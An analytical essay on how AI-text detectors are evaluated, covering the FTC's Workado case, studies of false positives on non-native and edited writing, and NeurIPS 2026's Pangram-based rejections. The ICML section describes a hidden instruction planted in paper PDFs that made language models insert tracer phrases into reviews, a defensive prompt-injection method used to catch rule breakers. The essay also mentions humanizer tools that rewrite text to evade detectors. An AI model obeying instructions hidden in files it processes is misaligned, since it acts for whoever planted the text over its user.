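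When users moved the cursor over a red passage, they saw a message that it "reads very robotic and therefore has a higher chance of being AI generated". This is an inference from style to origin. It is reasonable, because a program given only the text has little other evidence, and the students' model was nearly always right on research abstracts. But it can be wrong, since some people write stiffly and some AI-generated text reads naturally.

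Workado's website boasted that its detector was so good that it would "even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". In the students' tests, flagging a human text counted as an error and lowered the accuracy figure. If the detector is supposed to find AI-generated text, those flags are false positives. If it is supposed to find robotic writing, they may be correct, but then the 98.3 percent is irrelevant, because the students labeled each abstract by who or what had produced it, not by how it sounded.

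The orange message advised users to sound less robotic by changing their sentence structure and word choices. Someone who followed this advice with a ChatGPT draft might get a green result, even though ChatGPT wrote the draft. Workado also offered to do the rewriting, advertising that its "pro version" could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". Such rewriting changes a text's style but not its origin, and Workado in effect told customers to expect a different result afterwards. An advertisement is weak evidence of how the detector behaved, and a controlled experiment would be much better. Still, it is odd to promise both that a detector recognizes AI text and that a paraphrasing tool will stop it from doing so.

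Many customers may have wanted to know how others would react to a text, rather than where it came from. A marketer who has just generated some copy already knows its origin, but the advertisements warned that "AI detected" text might do worse with search engines, professors and readers. A perfect detector of origin would be useless for predicting their reactions, since it would flag the copy however thoroughly the marketer had rewritten it. To claim accuracy in such predictions, Workado would have needed data on how others reacted.

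### What the 53 percent measures

The FTC's April 2025 press release announcing the case also substituted one measure for another. It reported that "the accuracy rate on general-purpose content was just 53 percent" and attributed this to the complaint. But the complaint defines accuracy as the share of all items that the model classifies correctly, which it puts at 74.5 percent. Its 53.2 percent figure is the true positive rate, the share of AI-generated texts that the model detected.

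The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) also uses the word "accuracy", but more precisely, applying it only to non-academic text that is AI-generated. This usage is confusing but correct, because accuracy equals the true positive rate when every text tested is AI-generated.

How well the model did on human texts is missing from the complaint, but one can estimate it. Suppose both non-academic figures come from one test in which half the texts were AI-generated. Accuracy is then the average of the share of AI texts that the model flagged and the share of human texts that it passed:

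74.5 = (53.2 + share of human texts passed) / 2

The model therefore passed about 95.8 percent of the human texts and wrongly flagged about 4.2 percent. With these rates, the formulas for accuracy and positive predictive value give the following results for different mixes of text:

| | 10% AI text | 50% AI text | 90% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 74.5% | 57.5% |
| Flagged texts that are AI-generated | 58% | 93% | 99% |
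| Unflagged texts that are human | 95% | 67% | 19% |

The same detector could thus be "92 percent accurate" for a newspaper that receives little AI text and "57 percent accurate" for a marketing agency that produces a lot of it. The newspaper's figure is only slightly better than the 90 percent it would get by never flagging anything, and about four in ten of its flags would be wrong. At the agency, a flag would almost always be right, but the lack of a flag on a text would be very weak evidence that a human wrote it. No mix of texts would bring the accuracy up to 98.3 percent, because the highest the detector can reach is 95.8 percent, when every text is human-written.

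The calculation is valid only if the two figures come from the same test and that test was balanced. The FTC states neither, although the students did use equal numbers of human and AI texts for training. If only 40 percent of the test texts were AI-generated, the model would have correctly identified about 89 percent of the human ones, and its accuracy at 10 percent AI text would be about 85 percent instead of 91.5. The figure at 90 percent AI text would barely change, because so few of the texts would be human. The calculation also depends on the kind of assumption that got Workado into trouble, namely that both rates stay the same for marketing copy and for other generators.

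The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said in the press release that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is too harsh as a description of the whole product, because a coin would flag half of all human texts and, by this estimate, the detector flagged about one in 24. The complaint itself applies the comparison to someone who only wants to know whether their AI-generated copy would be detected. The comparison is fair there, because the 53 percent is the relevant number for that customer.

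The accuracy figure is less relevant to the harms the FTC describes when introducing the case, a student wrongly accused of cheating and a journalist whose article is rejected. Those harms depend on how often the detector flags human writing. The complaint doesn't give that rate, but it does document that the detector missed almost half of the AI-generated texts. Even a false positive rate of 4.2 percent would be bad for students, because the detector would wrongly flag 42 of every 1,000 essays they wrote themselves.

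### What the final order requires

The FTC announced in August 2025 that its commissioners had approved the settlement 3–0 after a public comment period. Its *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, covers any Workado product meant to detect AI-generated or AI-altered content, including images. Workado may make claims about how well such a product detects that content only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and it must be scientific where experts in the field would expect that.

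The list of records that Workado must keep is more specific, and a statistician might have written it. It includes:

- the reasons for choosing the test methods and metrics
- the test data, their sources and the share of each class
- any steps to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- statistical analyses such as confusion matrices, which are tables of true and false positives and negatives

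If Workado had kept and read such records for its 98.3 percent figure, it would almost certainly have noticed that the test data were academic, unlike its customers' texts.

The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the FTC goes to court over a violation in the meantime. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement and send the FTC yearly compliance reports for the first four years. The order doesn't require the company to pay a fine for the original claim or refund anyone.

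Workado does not have to publish its evidence, although the FTC once told the public that it would. The FTC's May 2025 analysis describes a provision requiring the company to post a statement of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions such a provision by title but does not contain it, and the same is true of the version proposed that April, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The FTC can ask for the records, but customers can't see them.

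In its comment on the proposed order, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) asked the FTC to also require independent testing of Workado's detector, because ordinary consumers cannot check such claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made the same request and also wanted Workado to state on its website how well the detector works. The FTC rejected both requests, replying that the ban on unsubstantiated claims and the requirement to keep evidence were enough.

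Independent testing would probably have exposed the problem with the marketing copy, but it would not by itself have settled what testers should count as a correct answer. For example, EPIC contrasts a gunshot detector's advertised accuracy of 90 percent with a report of 34 percent confirmed false positives. The two figures may not conflict, depending on whether the company meant the share of alerts that were right or the share of all sounds that its device classified correctly.

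The order doesn't require Workado to explain what an accuracy figure measures. The company need not tell customers whether "AI" includes a human draft that a model has polished, which generators and kinds of text it tested, or how the errors divide between human and AI writing. The ban on misleading claims might require it to disclose some of this, but that would have to be decided case by case. A claim that the detector finds "robotic" writing might fall outside the evidence rule, because the rule covers claims about detecting AI-generated or AI-altered content.

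The email that Workado has to send its subscribers repeats the confusion. In wording prescribed by the FTC, the company says it has stopped making the 98 percent claim and hopes customers will "use the tool as a guide to further improve your writing". The complaint contains no evidence that the detector can help people write better. The students tested whether their model could identify abstracts written by ChatGPT, not whether people's writing improved when they followed its advice.

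### "Accuracy" in later FTC cases and policy

The FTC has since acted against other sellers of AI products, but at least two of the later cases concern different kinds of claims. Air AI settled in March 2026 over promises about business growth, earnings and refunds, according to Law360's *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims* (2026). In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an AI-powered "Active Listening" marketing service.

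In July 2026, the FTC used the word "accuracy" again, with a different meaning, when it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarizes the proposal, under which a company that steers a model away from a correct answer without telling users may be deceiving them. The FTC (2026) explained that the proposal follows an executive order about state laws that require companies to alter what the order calls the "truthful outputs of AI models". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI initiatives had mostly dealt with deceptive claims about what a product could do.

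Both the proposal and the Workado case rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. Accuracy in the Workado case meant correctly identifying a text's origin, whereas in the proposal it means that a model's answers are true.

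## An experiment on whether AI-text detectors respond to origin or to style

Workado's product treated a "robotic" style as a sign of AI origin. Researchers have tested whether other detectors do the same, most directly by comparing human-written documents before and after a human editor revised them.

### How detectors work

Many detectors use a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, which is a word or part of one). AI-generated text tends to consist of words that such a model rates as likely. The simplest detectors average this over the whole text. A common measure is perplexity:

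Perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the words)

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Human writing usually has a higher perplexity than AI writing. Related statistics use each word's rank in the model's list of candidates, or entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty at each point.

Predictability also depends on a text's subject and its writer's vocabulary, so some later detectors compare probabilities instead. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual words with that of other words the model could have produced in their place. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two models assign.

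Trained classifiers learn from examples of human and AI writing and can pick up any difference between the two sets, including differences that have little to do with AI. Pangram and Originality.ai sell detectors of this kind, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector produces only a prediction and a score, with no evidence like the copied source that a plagiarism checker can show.

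### The TOEFL essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5 percent of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

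The researchers suspected that limited vocabulary caused the false flags, so they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The share flagged as AI-written fell from 61 to 12 percent. If the detectors responded to origin, the share should have risen or stayed the same, because ChatGPT had now supplied some of the words. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 percent. This rise is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT's involvement could explain part of it.

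Liang and colleagues warned that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. People still cite the 61 percent figure as evidence about current tools. For example, *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), which advises universities, opens with it. A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports a similar gap across six experiments, with median false positive rates of 55.7 percent for non-native writers and 3.2 percent for native ones. But a university can't learn from a median over experiments how its own detector behaves. Comparisons between groups of writers are also weakened by other differences between the groups. TOEFL candidates and American eighth-graders, for instance, differ in age, topic and task.

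### The same document before and after editing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided that weakness by comparing each document with its edited version. They used 135,389 documents from 2018 to 2025 that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company. Slightly more than half were academic manuscripts, and most of the rest were application documents. Professional human editors corrected grammar, word choice and clarity but had instructions to preserve the meaning.

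Since humans wrote both versions, a detector that responds only to AI origin should give them the same score. The comparison is therefore a test of discriminant validity. The researchers ran 13 public detectors without adjusting them, converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as a flag. For the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as free of AI writing, the results were:

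| Detector | Method | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing | Shift in score (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.29 |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.6% | 99.7% | +0.19 |
| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.44 |
| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.34 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood comparison | 24.7% | 30.1% | +0.21 |
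| LastDE+ | Likelihood comparison | 19.5% | 26.4% | +0.28 |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Likelihood comparison | 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.17 |
| DiVeye | Likelihood comparison | 2.1% | 0.9% | +0.16 |
| BiScope | Likelihood comparison | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.49 |
| Binoculars | Likelihood comparison | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.06 |
| RoBERTa | Classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% | +0.09 |
| MAGE | Classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% | −0.36 |
| RADAR | Classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% | −0.27 |

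On the same human texts, the detectors' false positive rates range from almost 0 to 100 percent. The paper reports these rates twice with slightly different figures, such as 88.3 percent for RADAR in one place, but the pattern is the same. The extreme rates are partly due to the cut-off. Log-rank has no natural scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers had to choose a formula to convert its scores, and the average document scored 0.98. A different formula could have given Log-rank a false positive rate near zero.

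The shifts in the detectors' results are more informative, because editing should not have changed any of them. Editing made MAGE much less likely to flag a document, but it made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to flag one. Whether hiring an editor lowers a writer's risk of a false accusation therefore depends on which detector the accuser uses.

The shifts also grew with the amount of editing. Over the whole period, MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. The entropy detector's scores tended to rise more in more heavily edited documents. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4 percent of the variation in any detector's shifts, so it is a poor predictor of how a particular document's score will change.

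Park and colleagues report that only 7 of the 13 shifts were large enough to matter in practice. That count fits a cutoff of 0.2 in either direction for Cohen's d over all years, the usual minimum for a small effect. Cohen's d divides the average change by the spread in the data, so a tiny change can qualify if it is consistent. Log-rank is among the seven, even though its average score rose by only 0.001 and it flagged everything before and after. Fast-DetectGPT just misses at 0.18, but its false positive rate rose by 4.6 points. Flag rates are a better measure of changes in verdicts, and they moved by more than 4 points for four detectors, MAGE, RADAR, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+.

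AI use by the editors probably doesn't explain the shifts. Wordvice let them use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but prohibited AI rewriting. Some may have broken that rule after ChatGPT appeared, but most of the shifts were larger before then. Some authors may have used machine translation for their drafts, which would make "human" a doubtful label for those texts, but that wouldn't explain why the same edits moved different detectors' results in opposite directions.

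A bigger gap is that the experiment contains no AI-generated texts. Binoculars hardly reacted to editing and almost never flagged a human document, as a good measure of origin should, but a program that never flags anything would do just as well on this test. The study also left out commercial detectors. One of its three authors, Jeong, works for Wordvice, which might benefit from advertising that editing protects writers from suspicion, but these results would not help it make that claim.

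MAGE's results over time give another reason to doubt it. MAGE flagged 21.9 percent of the unedited documents from 2018 to 2022 but only 10.1 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. AI use among such writers presumably rose after ChatGPT's release, so the flagged share should have risen too if MAGE detected AI origin. The mix of documents may also have changed, but only a large change would have hidden such a rise.

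### Commercial detectors on human writing

Commercial detectors pass this test when essays from different years are compared. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. GPTZero classified at least one essay as AI-written with high confidence for 0.5 to 1.4 percent of applicants in the three admissions cycles up to 2022, and for 56 percent by 2025. Pangram's figure rose from at most 0.5 percent to 46 percent. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used AI, so nobody can check the later figures against admitted use, but a change in human style alone could hardly produce such a large increase.

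Many of the applicants were international, so the study also bears on the TOEFL result. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that the false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is much better evidence about current detectors than the 2023 essays, though applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than many language learners. GPTZero gave the researchers free access.

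Two other tests used published writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Half were excerpts from old novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. Four AI models then each wrote a matching set of 1,992 passages. Epoch AI tested the detector versions of June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, all from before 2022. The shares of human texts wrongly flagged were:

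| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, cut-off 0.5 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues, per essay | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |

In the Chicago test, an open-source RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output flagged 95 percent of the human passages, so its near-total failure in the editing experiment probably had little to do with non-native English.

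As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no errors on n independent texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n. For Pangram, that limit is 0.15 percent in the Chicago test and 0.6 percent in Epoch AI's, or slightly more in the latter because it used several passages by each author. Pangram's own figure for its newest version is far lower, at 0.0041 percent of English texts, or about one in 24,000, according to *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报. Neither test was nearly large enough to confirm that figure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) comes closer, with 2 flags among 20,100 web pages from a control period that the study treats as free of AI text.

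A detector can also easily achieve a low false positive rate by flagging very little. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* makes this point about a test in which Pangram and Originality.ai recognized human texts that other detectors got wrong every time. At the 0.5 cut-off in the Chicago test, Originality.ai missed 37 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. Pangram missed 1 to 3 percent of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them, and GPTZero missed 0.3 to 3 percent, so neither achieved its low false positive rate by flagging too little.

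Epoch AI also ran nearly the reverse of the editing experiment, changing the style of the text while keeping its origin AI. When it gave three AI models a simple prompt, the detectors caught nearly everything. When it showed the models five passages by an author and asked them to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10 percent, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. For scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more. Even the best detectors therefore respond to style, though on these texts their errors were mostly missing AI writing rather than flagging human writing as AI.

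### Assisted and generated text

These tests compare texts written entirely by people with texts written entirely by models. Many real texts are neither. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each, with different amounts of human material to work from. The researchers then ran every version through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer", which is a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. For the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram and GPTZero flagged these shares:

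| Version | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0% | 0% |
| AI rewrite of the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| AI rewrite of the abstract, using the full article | 80% | 45% |
| New AI abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All three AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues call rewriting only the abstract a "light" edit and use it as a stand-in for AI assistance that guidelines allow. But their prompt asked the model to make the text sound better and more human-like, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. Flagging the result is reasonable if the question is whether a model produced the wording. The flag becomes a false accusation only if someone takes it to mean that the author did not do the work.

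The 64 percent is therefore a success rate if the correct label for a rewritten abstract is "AI", in which case Pangram missed the other 36 percent, but an error rate if the correct label is "human" because the ideas came from a person. The paper explains this in an appendix and warns against treating the two readings as parts of one table of errors, though its abstract presents the flags on "honest" editing alongside the misses after humanizing.

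In this experiment, a single score can't reliably separate abstracts that AI rewrote from those it generated. If an instructor received equal numbers of each, about 40 percent of the abstracts Pangram flagged would be rewrites. Changing the cut-off hardly helps. For the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of rewrites flagged only from 85 to 80 percent, because many rewrites score close to 1.

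*Nature* found the same problem in a test reported by 科技日报. Elena Vicario, who heads research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, drafted an article without AI, had a model polish it and then edited it again. An older version of Pangram rated the article 100 percent AI, and the newest version rated it 96 percent. Pangram explained that its program divides a text into segments, classifies each as human, AI or mixed, and calculates the percentage from those classifications. The 96 percent therefore summarizes how the segments were classified, though many users would read it as an estimate of how much of the article a model wrote.

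Pangram advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" next to "Detects AI Assistance" on its home page, *AI Detector*. It seems to be less reliable at detecting AI assistance than at detecting fully AI-written text. In the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram classified at most 0.1 percent as AI-written, but between 1.4 and 2.8 percent as either AI-written or mixed. With five essays per applicant, between 6 and 12 percent of applicants had at least one essay classified as AI-written or mixed. A college that forbids all AI help and acts on "mixed" verdicts can't rely on the low error rate of the "AI" verdict.

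### Which verdicts the evidence supports

For English prose of a few hundred words or more, an "AI" verdict from Pangram or GPTZero is good evidence that a model produced much of the wording. The tests behind this cover several genres, and the admissions essays include many by non-native writers. A verdict from Originality.ai is weaker evidence, because the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of the fiction in Epoch AI's test. The public detectors in the editing experiment would need a properly chosen cut-off and a test on AI-generated text before their verdicts could count as evidence. Even with a good cut-off, MAGE, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ would still be sensitive to editing.

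Detectors are more likely to misclassify short texts. Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5 percent for Pangram and 3.3 percent for GPTZero on passages under 50 words, depending on the genre. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Pangram's newest version still missed 29 percent of the non-English machine-written texts in the benchmark that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used.

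A "human" verdict deserves less trust because writers have several ways to avoid detection. How well these work depends on the tools. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages that StealthGPT, another humanizer, rewrote for the Chicago test, but it missed almost everything that Undetectable AI rewrote. When evasion works, the people most likely to be flagged are those who used AI without hiding it, including some whose institution allowed it.

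## NeurIPS 2026: using a detector score to decide who broke a rule

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, ran into this difficulty in 2026 in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Authors could use AI tools in their research, but humans had to write the final paper and could use AI "only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes" to the text. Authors also had to say how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

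The track's chairs checked the submissions with Pangram. NeurIPS (2026) then announced in a blog post that it would reject 178 of about 970 papers (18.4 percent) without reviewing them. Another 123 papers (12.7 percent) faced rejection unless their authors could prove that they had complied. All 301 papers had a Pangram score above some threshold, and for 200 of them the chairs list no other evidence.

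### From text windows to rejection

Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text and flags the window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flagged. A score of 100 means that Pangram flagged every window, which can happen even if people wrote many of the words. The chairs warn against reading this score as "100 percent AI-generated".

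On the first run, 28.2 percent of the submissions scored 100. The chairs worried that a short AI passage could cause Pangram to flag a whole window, so they repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words:

| Window length | Papers scoring at least 50 | At least 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

The number of papers scoring 90 or more fell from about 415 to about 123, although the papers themselves were the same. Shorter windows separate AI passages from the human text around them, as the chairs wanted, but they also give the detector less evidence, so it misses more AI text. To see how much more, the chairs had ChatGPT generate ten "position papers". With the standard windows, all ten scored 100. With 100-word windows, they averaged 91 and seven reached 90. With 50-word windows, they averaged 62 and none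 reached 90.

Missed AI text probably explains less than half of the drop. If all the papers that first scored 90 or more had been like ChatGPT's ten, three in ten would have dropped out, and the share would have fallen from 42.7 to about 30 percent. It fell to 12.7 percent, so many of these papers probably mixed human and AI passages, or contained edited text that Pangram detects as AI only in longer stretches.

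The chairs settled on 100-word windows and set these thresholds:

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection without appeal | At least 90 | None | 77 |
| Rejection without appeal | At least 80 | An author had submitted several solo-authored papers, or had another paper rejected without review | 79 |
| Rejection without appeal | At least 50 | The author denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 |
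| Rejection unless the authors prove compliance | 80 to 90 | None | 123 |

(About 123 papers scored 90 or more, so some 46 of them presumably met one of the further conditions and are in those rows.)

These thresholds are fairly cautious. About 600 papers scored at least 50, and roughly half of those went unpunished. But the further conditions add less evidence than they seem to. An author's other rejected paper was probably also rejected because of Pangram, so it isn't an independent sign of guilt.

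A denial of AI use is more relevant because it changes what the chairs need to show. Evidence that a model wrote much of the paper would directly contradict the author, and a detector of origin is the right tool for finding it. But the condition is harsh on authors the detector misjudges. An author who truthfully denied using AI but scored 60 would lose the paper without an appeal, while one who scored 85 and admitted to some AI editing could still make a case.

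### What the chairs' tests established

As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers accepted in 2022 by FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble NeurIPS position papers. The papers predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50 or higher. By the 3/n rule of thumb, at most about 2 percent of such papers would score that high. This is good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes human-written papers of this kind for AI-written ones.

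However, the control doesn't include AI copy-editing, which the NeurIPS rule allowed, because no author in 2022 could have asked ChatGPT to polish a draft. To estimate how often they would accuse someone who had followed the rule, the chairs needed papers that people had written and AI had copy-edited.

Their other experiment did test this, on a small scale. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, process it in various ways:

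- Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly allowed.
- Heavy line editing, restructuring, translation and repeated back-and-forth editing were borderline.
- Generating a passage from a one-sentence plan, changing the argument, or writing a new passage that a person then touched up was clearly forbidden.

Pangram flagged the passages from clearly forbidden uses and none of those from permitted uses. The chairs also had the model complete passages that a human had begun, and Pangram never flagged one in which the model wrote 20 percent or less.

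Ten passages can't rule out a fairly high error rate. If Pangram flags a share r of properly copy-edited passages, the probability that it flags none in ten is (1 − r)^10. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 26 percent. The chairs tested two clearly permitted uses on the same ten passages, so the results don't count as twenty independent trials. They would have needed about 300 passages without a flag to lower the upper limit to 1 percent.

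The chairs acted only when Pangram had flagged most of a paper, which protects authors against scattered errors but not against consistent errors caused by their style. If each window had an independent 26 percent chance of a false flag, a paper with 60 windows would practically never have 80 percent of them flagged. But the windows of a paper aren't independent, because the same people wrote them and probably used the same tool to edit them. If Pangram wrongly flags a writer's polished prose as AI text in one window, it may well do so in most of the others.

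In the chairs' data, Pangram gave a score of 50 or more to only 2 of the 204 papers accepted by FAccT in 2025. The chairs don't use this result to assess the effect of ordinary copy-editing, but it is more reassuring on that point. Many of those authors had probably used AI to improve their English, so there would probably be more than two high scores if copy-editing often caused them. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows how many did use AI, and models and editing habits may have changed by 2026.

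How many of the 301 papers the chairs may have wrongly acted against depends heavily on the error rate for authors who followed the rule. Call this rate f. If the thresholds caught every violator, the number of violators V follows from

301 = V + f × (969 − V)

and the remaining flags are mistakes. If the thresholds missed some violators, there were fewer rule-abiding papers to flag by mistake, so these figures are upper limits:

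| Share of rule-abiding papers caught by mistake | Wrongly flagged papers, at most | Share of the 301 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 2% |
| 5% | 35 | 12% |
| 10% | 74 | 25% |
| 26% | 235 | 78% |

The 2025 papers make the last row unlikely, but the ten-passage experiment alone can't exclude it. The chairs also cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1 percent, which is consistent with the independent tests. That rate measures how often Pangram flags fully human writing, so it doesn't show which row applies to authors who let AI polish their papers.

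### Who has to prove what

The chairs had reasons for the rule that don't depend on Pangram. They argued that AI-generated text often reads smoothly while departing from what its authors meant, so reviewers have to do the checking that the authors skipped. They also argued that when the text is good, it's unclear who deserves credit. They accepted that an author might use a model only to rephrase their own ideas and then check every line. But a reader can't tell such a paper from a careless one, and they thought too many authors had broken the rule for the conference to rely on declarations.

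The chairs therefore put the burden of proof on the authors. To appeal, authors had to supply a version history by June 15, 2026, and identify the text before AI edited it, the text right after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substantive content and that humans had checked the result. The chairs argued that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of making fine distinctions among people who use AI extensively.

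This is reasonable in that authors have the drafts and the conference doesn't. But the policy had asked authors to declare their AI use, not to keep a record of every stage. Someone who wrote in an editor without version history might be unable to prove anything, however little AI they used. The chairs said they might accept "well-motivated equivalents", which may help some of these authors.

The appeal also tested something different from the rule. Suppose an author wrote a complete draft, had a model reword every sentence without changing the content, and then checked the result carefully. That goes well beyond copy-editing, so it seems to break the rule as written, but the author could meet the conditions for an appeal. Pangram classifies text by where the wording came from, the rule limits what AI may do to the text, and the appeal depends on where the substance came from and whether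 people verified it, so an author can pass one of these tests and fail another.

One rejected researcher objected that Pangram was uncalibrated, meaning that nobody had established how often a given score is right for such papers. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher also ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24 and 69. What these scores show depends on how the chairs wrote those papers. If they used AI only for polishing, Pangram flags a lot of permitted editing. If they let a model draft passages, perhaps for a venue that allowed it, Pangram may have been right. None of the scores reached 80, but a submission with a score of 69 would have been rejected if its authors had declared no AI use.

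The chairs announced their decisions before the appeals, so their post doesn't include how many succeeded. Even that number would give only a rough estimate of the false alarms among papers scoring between 80 and 90. Some authors who broke the rule could win an appeal, like the one with the reworded draft. Others who followed it may not appeal because they lack records or don't think it's worth the effort.

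### Hidden instructions at ICML

ICML, which gave its reviewers two AI policies, found violators in 2026 without judging anyone's style. Its organizers looked only at reviewers under Policy A, which banned language models entirely. These reviewers had either chosen that policy or said they would accept either, and they had explicitly agreed to follow it.

As Agarwal and colleagues explain, the organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper. Human readers wouldn't see it, but it told any language model that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would usually submit both phrases. A person then checked each suspicious review, in case the reviewer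 was only pointing out the hidden text.

The organizers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference. The original announcement by Agarwal and colleagues linked the 497 rejected papers to all 506 reviewers. The corrected version links the papers to 398 reviewers who were reviewing because they had submitted work themselves. The other 108 had no active submission for which they were the designated reviewer. The conference deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

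The organizers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A. This is a much stronger guarantee than a false positive rate of 0.0001 per review, which would allow several mistakes among tens of thousands of reviews. The organizers chose the phrases at random, so they could calculate the chance of a coincidence instead of estimating it from samples of human writing.

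The method is much worse at finding every violator. In the organizers' experiments, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. But reviewers could remove the instruction or edit the phrases out, and the trick was publicly known for almost the entire review period, so the 795 reviews are a minimum.

Under Policy A, any use of a language model broke the rule, so evidence of AI use was also evidence of a violation. Policy B allowed some uses, so if the same two phrases had appeared in a Policy B review, the organizers would still have had to find out whether the model had formed the judgement or only helped with the wording. They took no action against Policy B reviewers, and they said they weren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews.

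NeurIPS couldn't simply have copied this method. A conference controls the files it sends to reviewers, but authors write their papers before the conference sees them. NeurIPS could have adopted a rule like Policy A and banned all use of AI in the writing, so that its detector tested for what the rule prohibited. But that would also have forbidden AI copy-editing, which is particularly useful to people who write in a second language.

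### Making the rule part of the test

In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) argue that conferences should ask whether a text was produced in a permitted way instead of whether it contains AI writing. They describe appropriate use as a relation between a text, the workflow that produced it and the rule that applied to a person in a given role.

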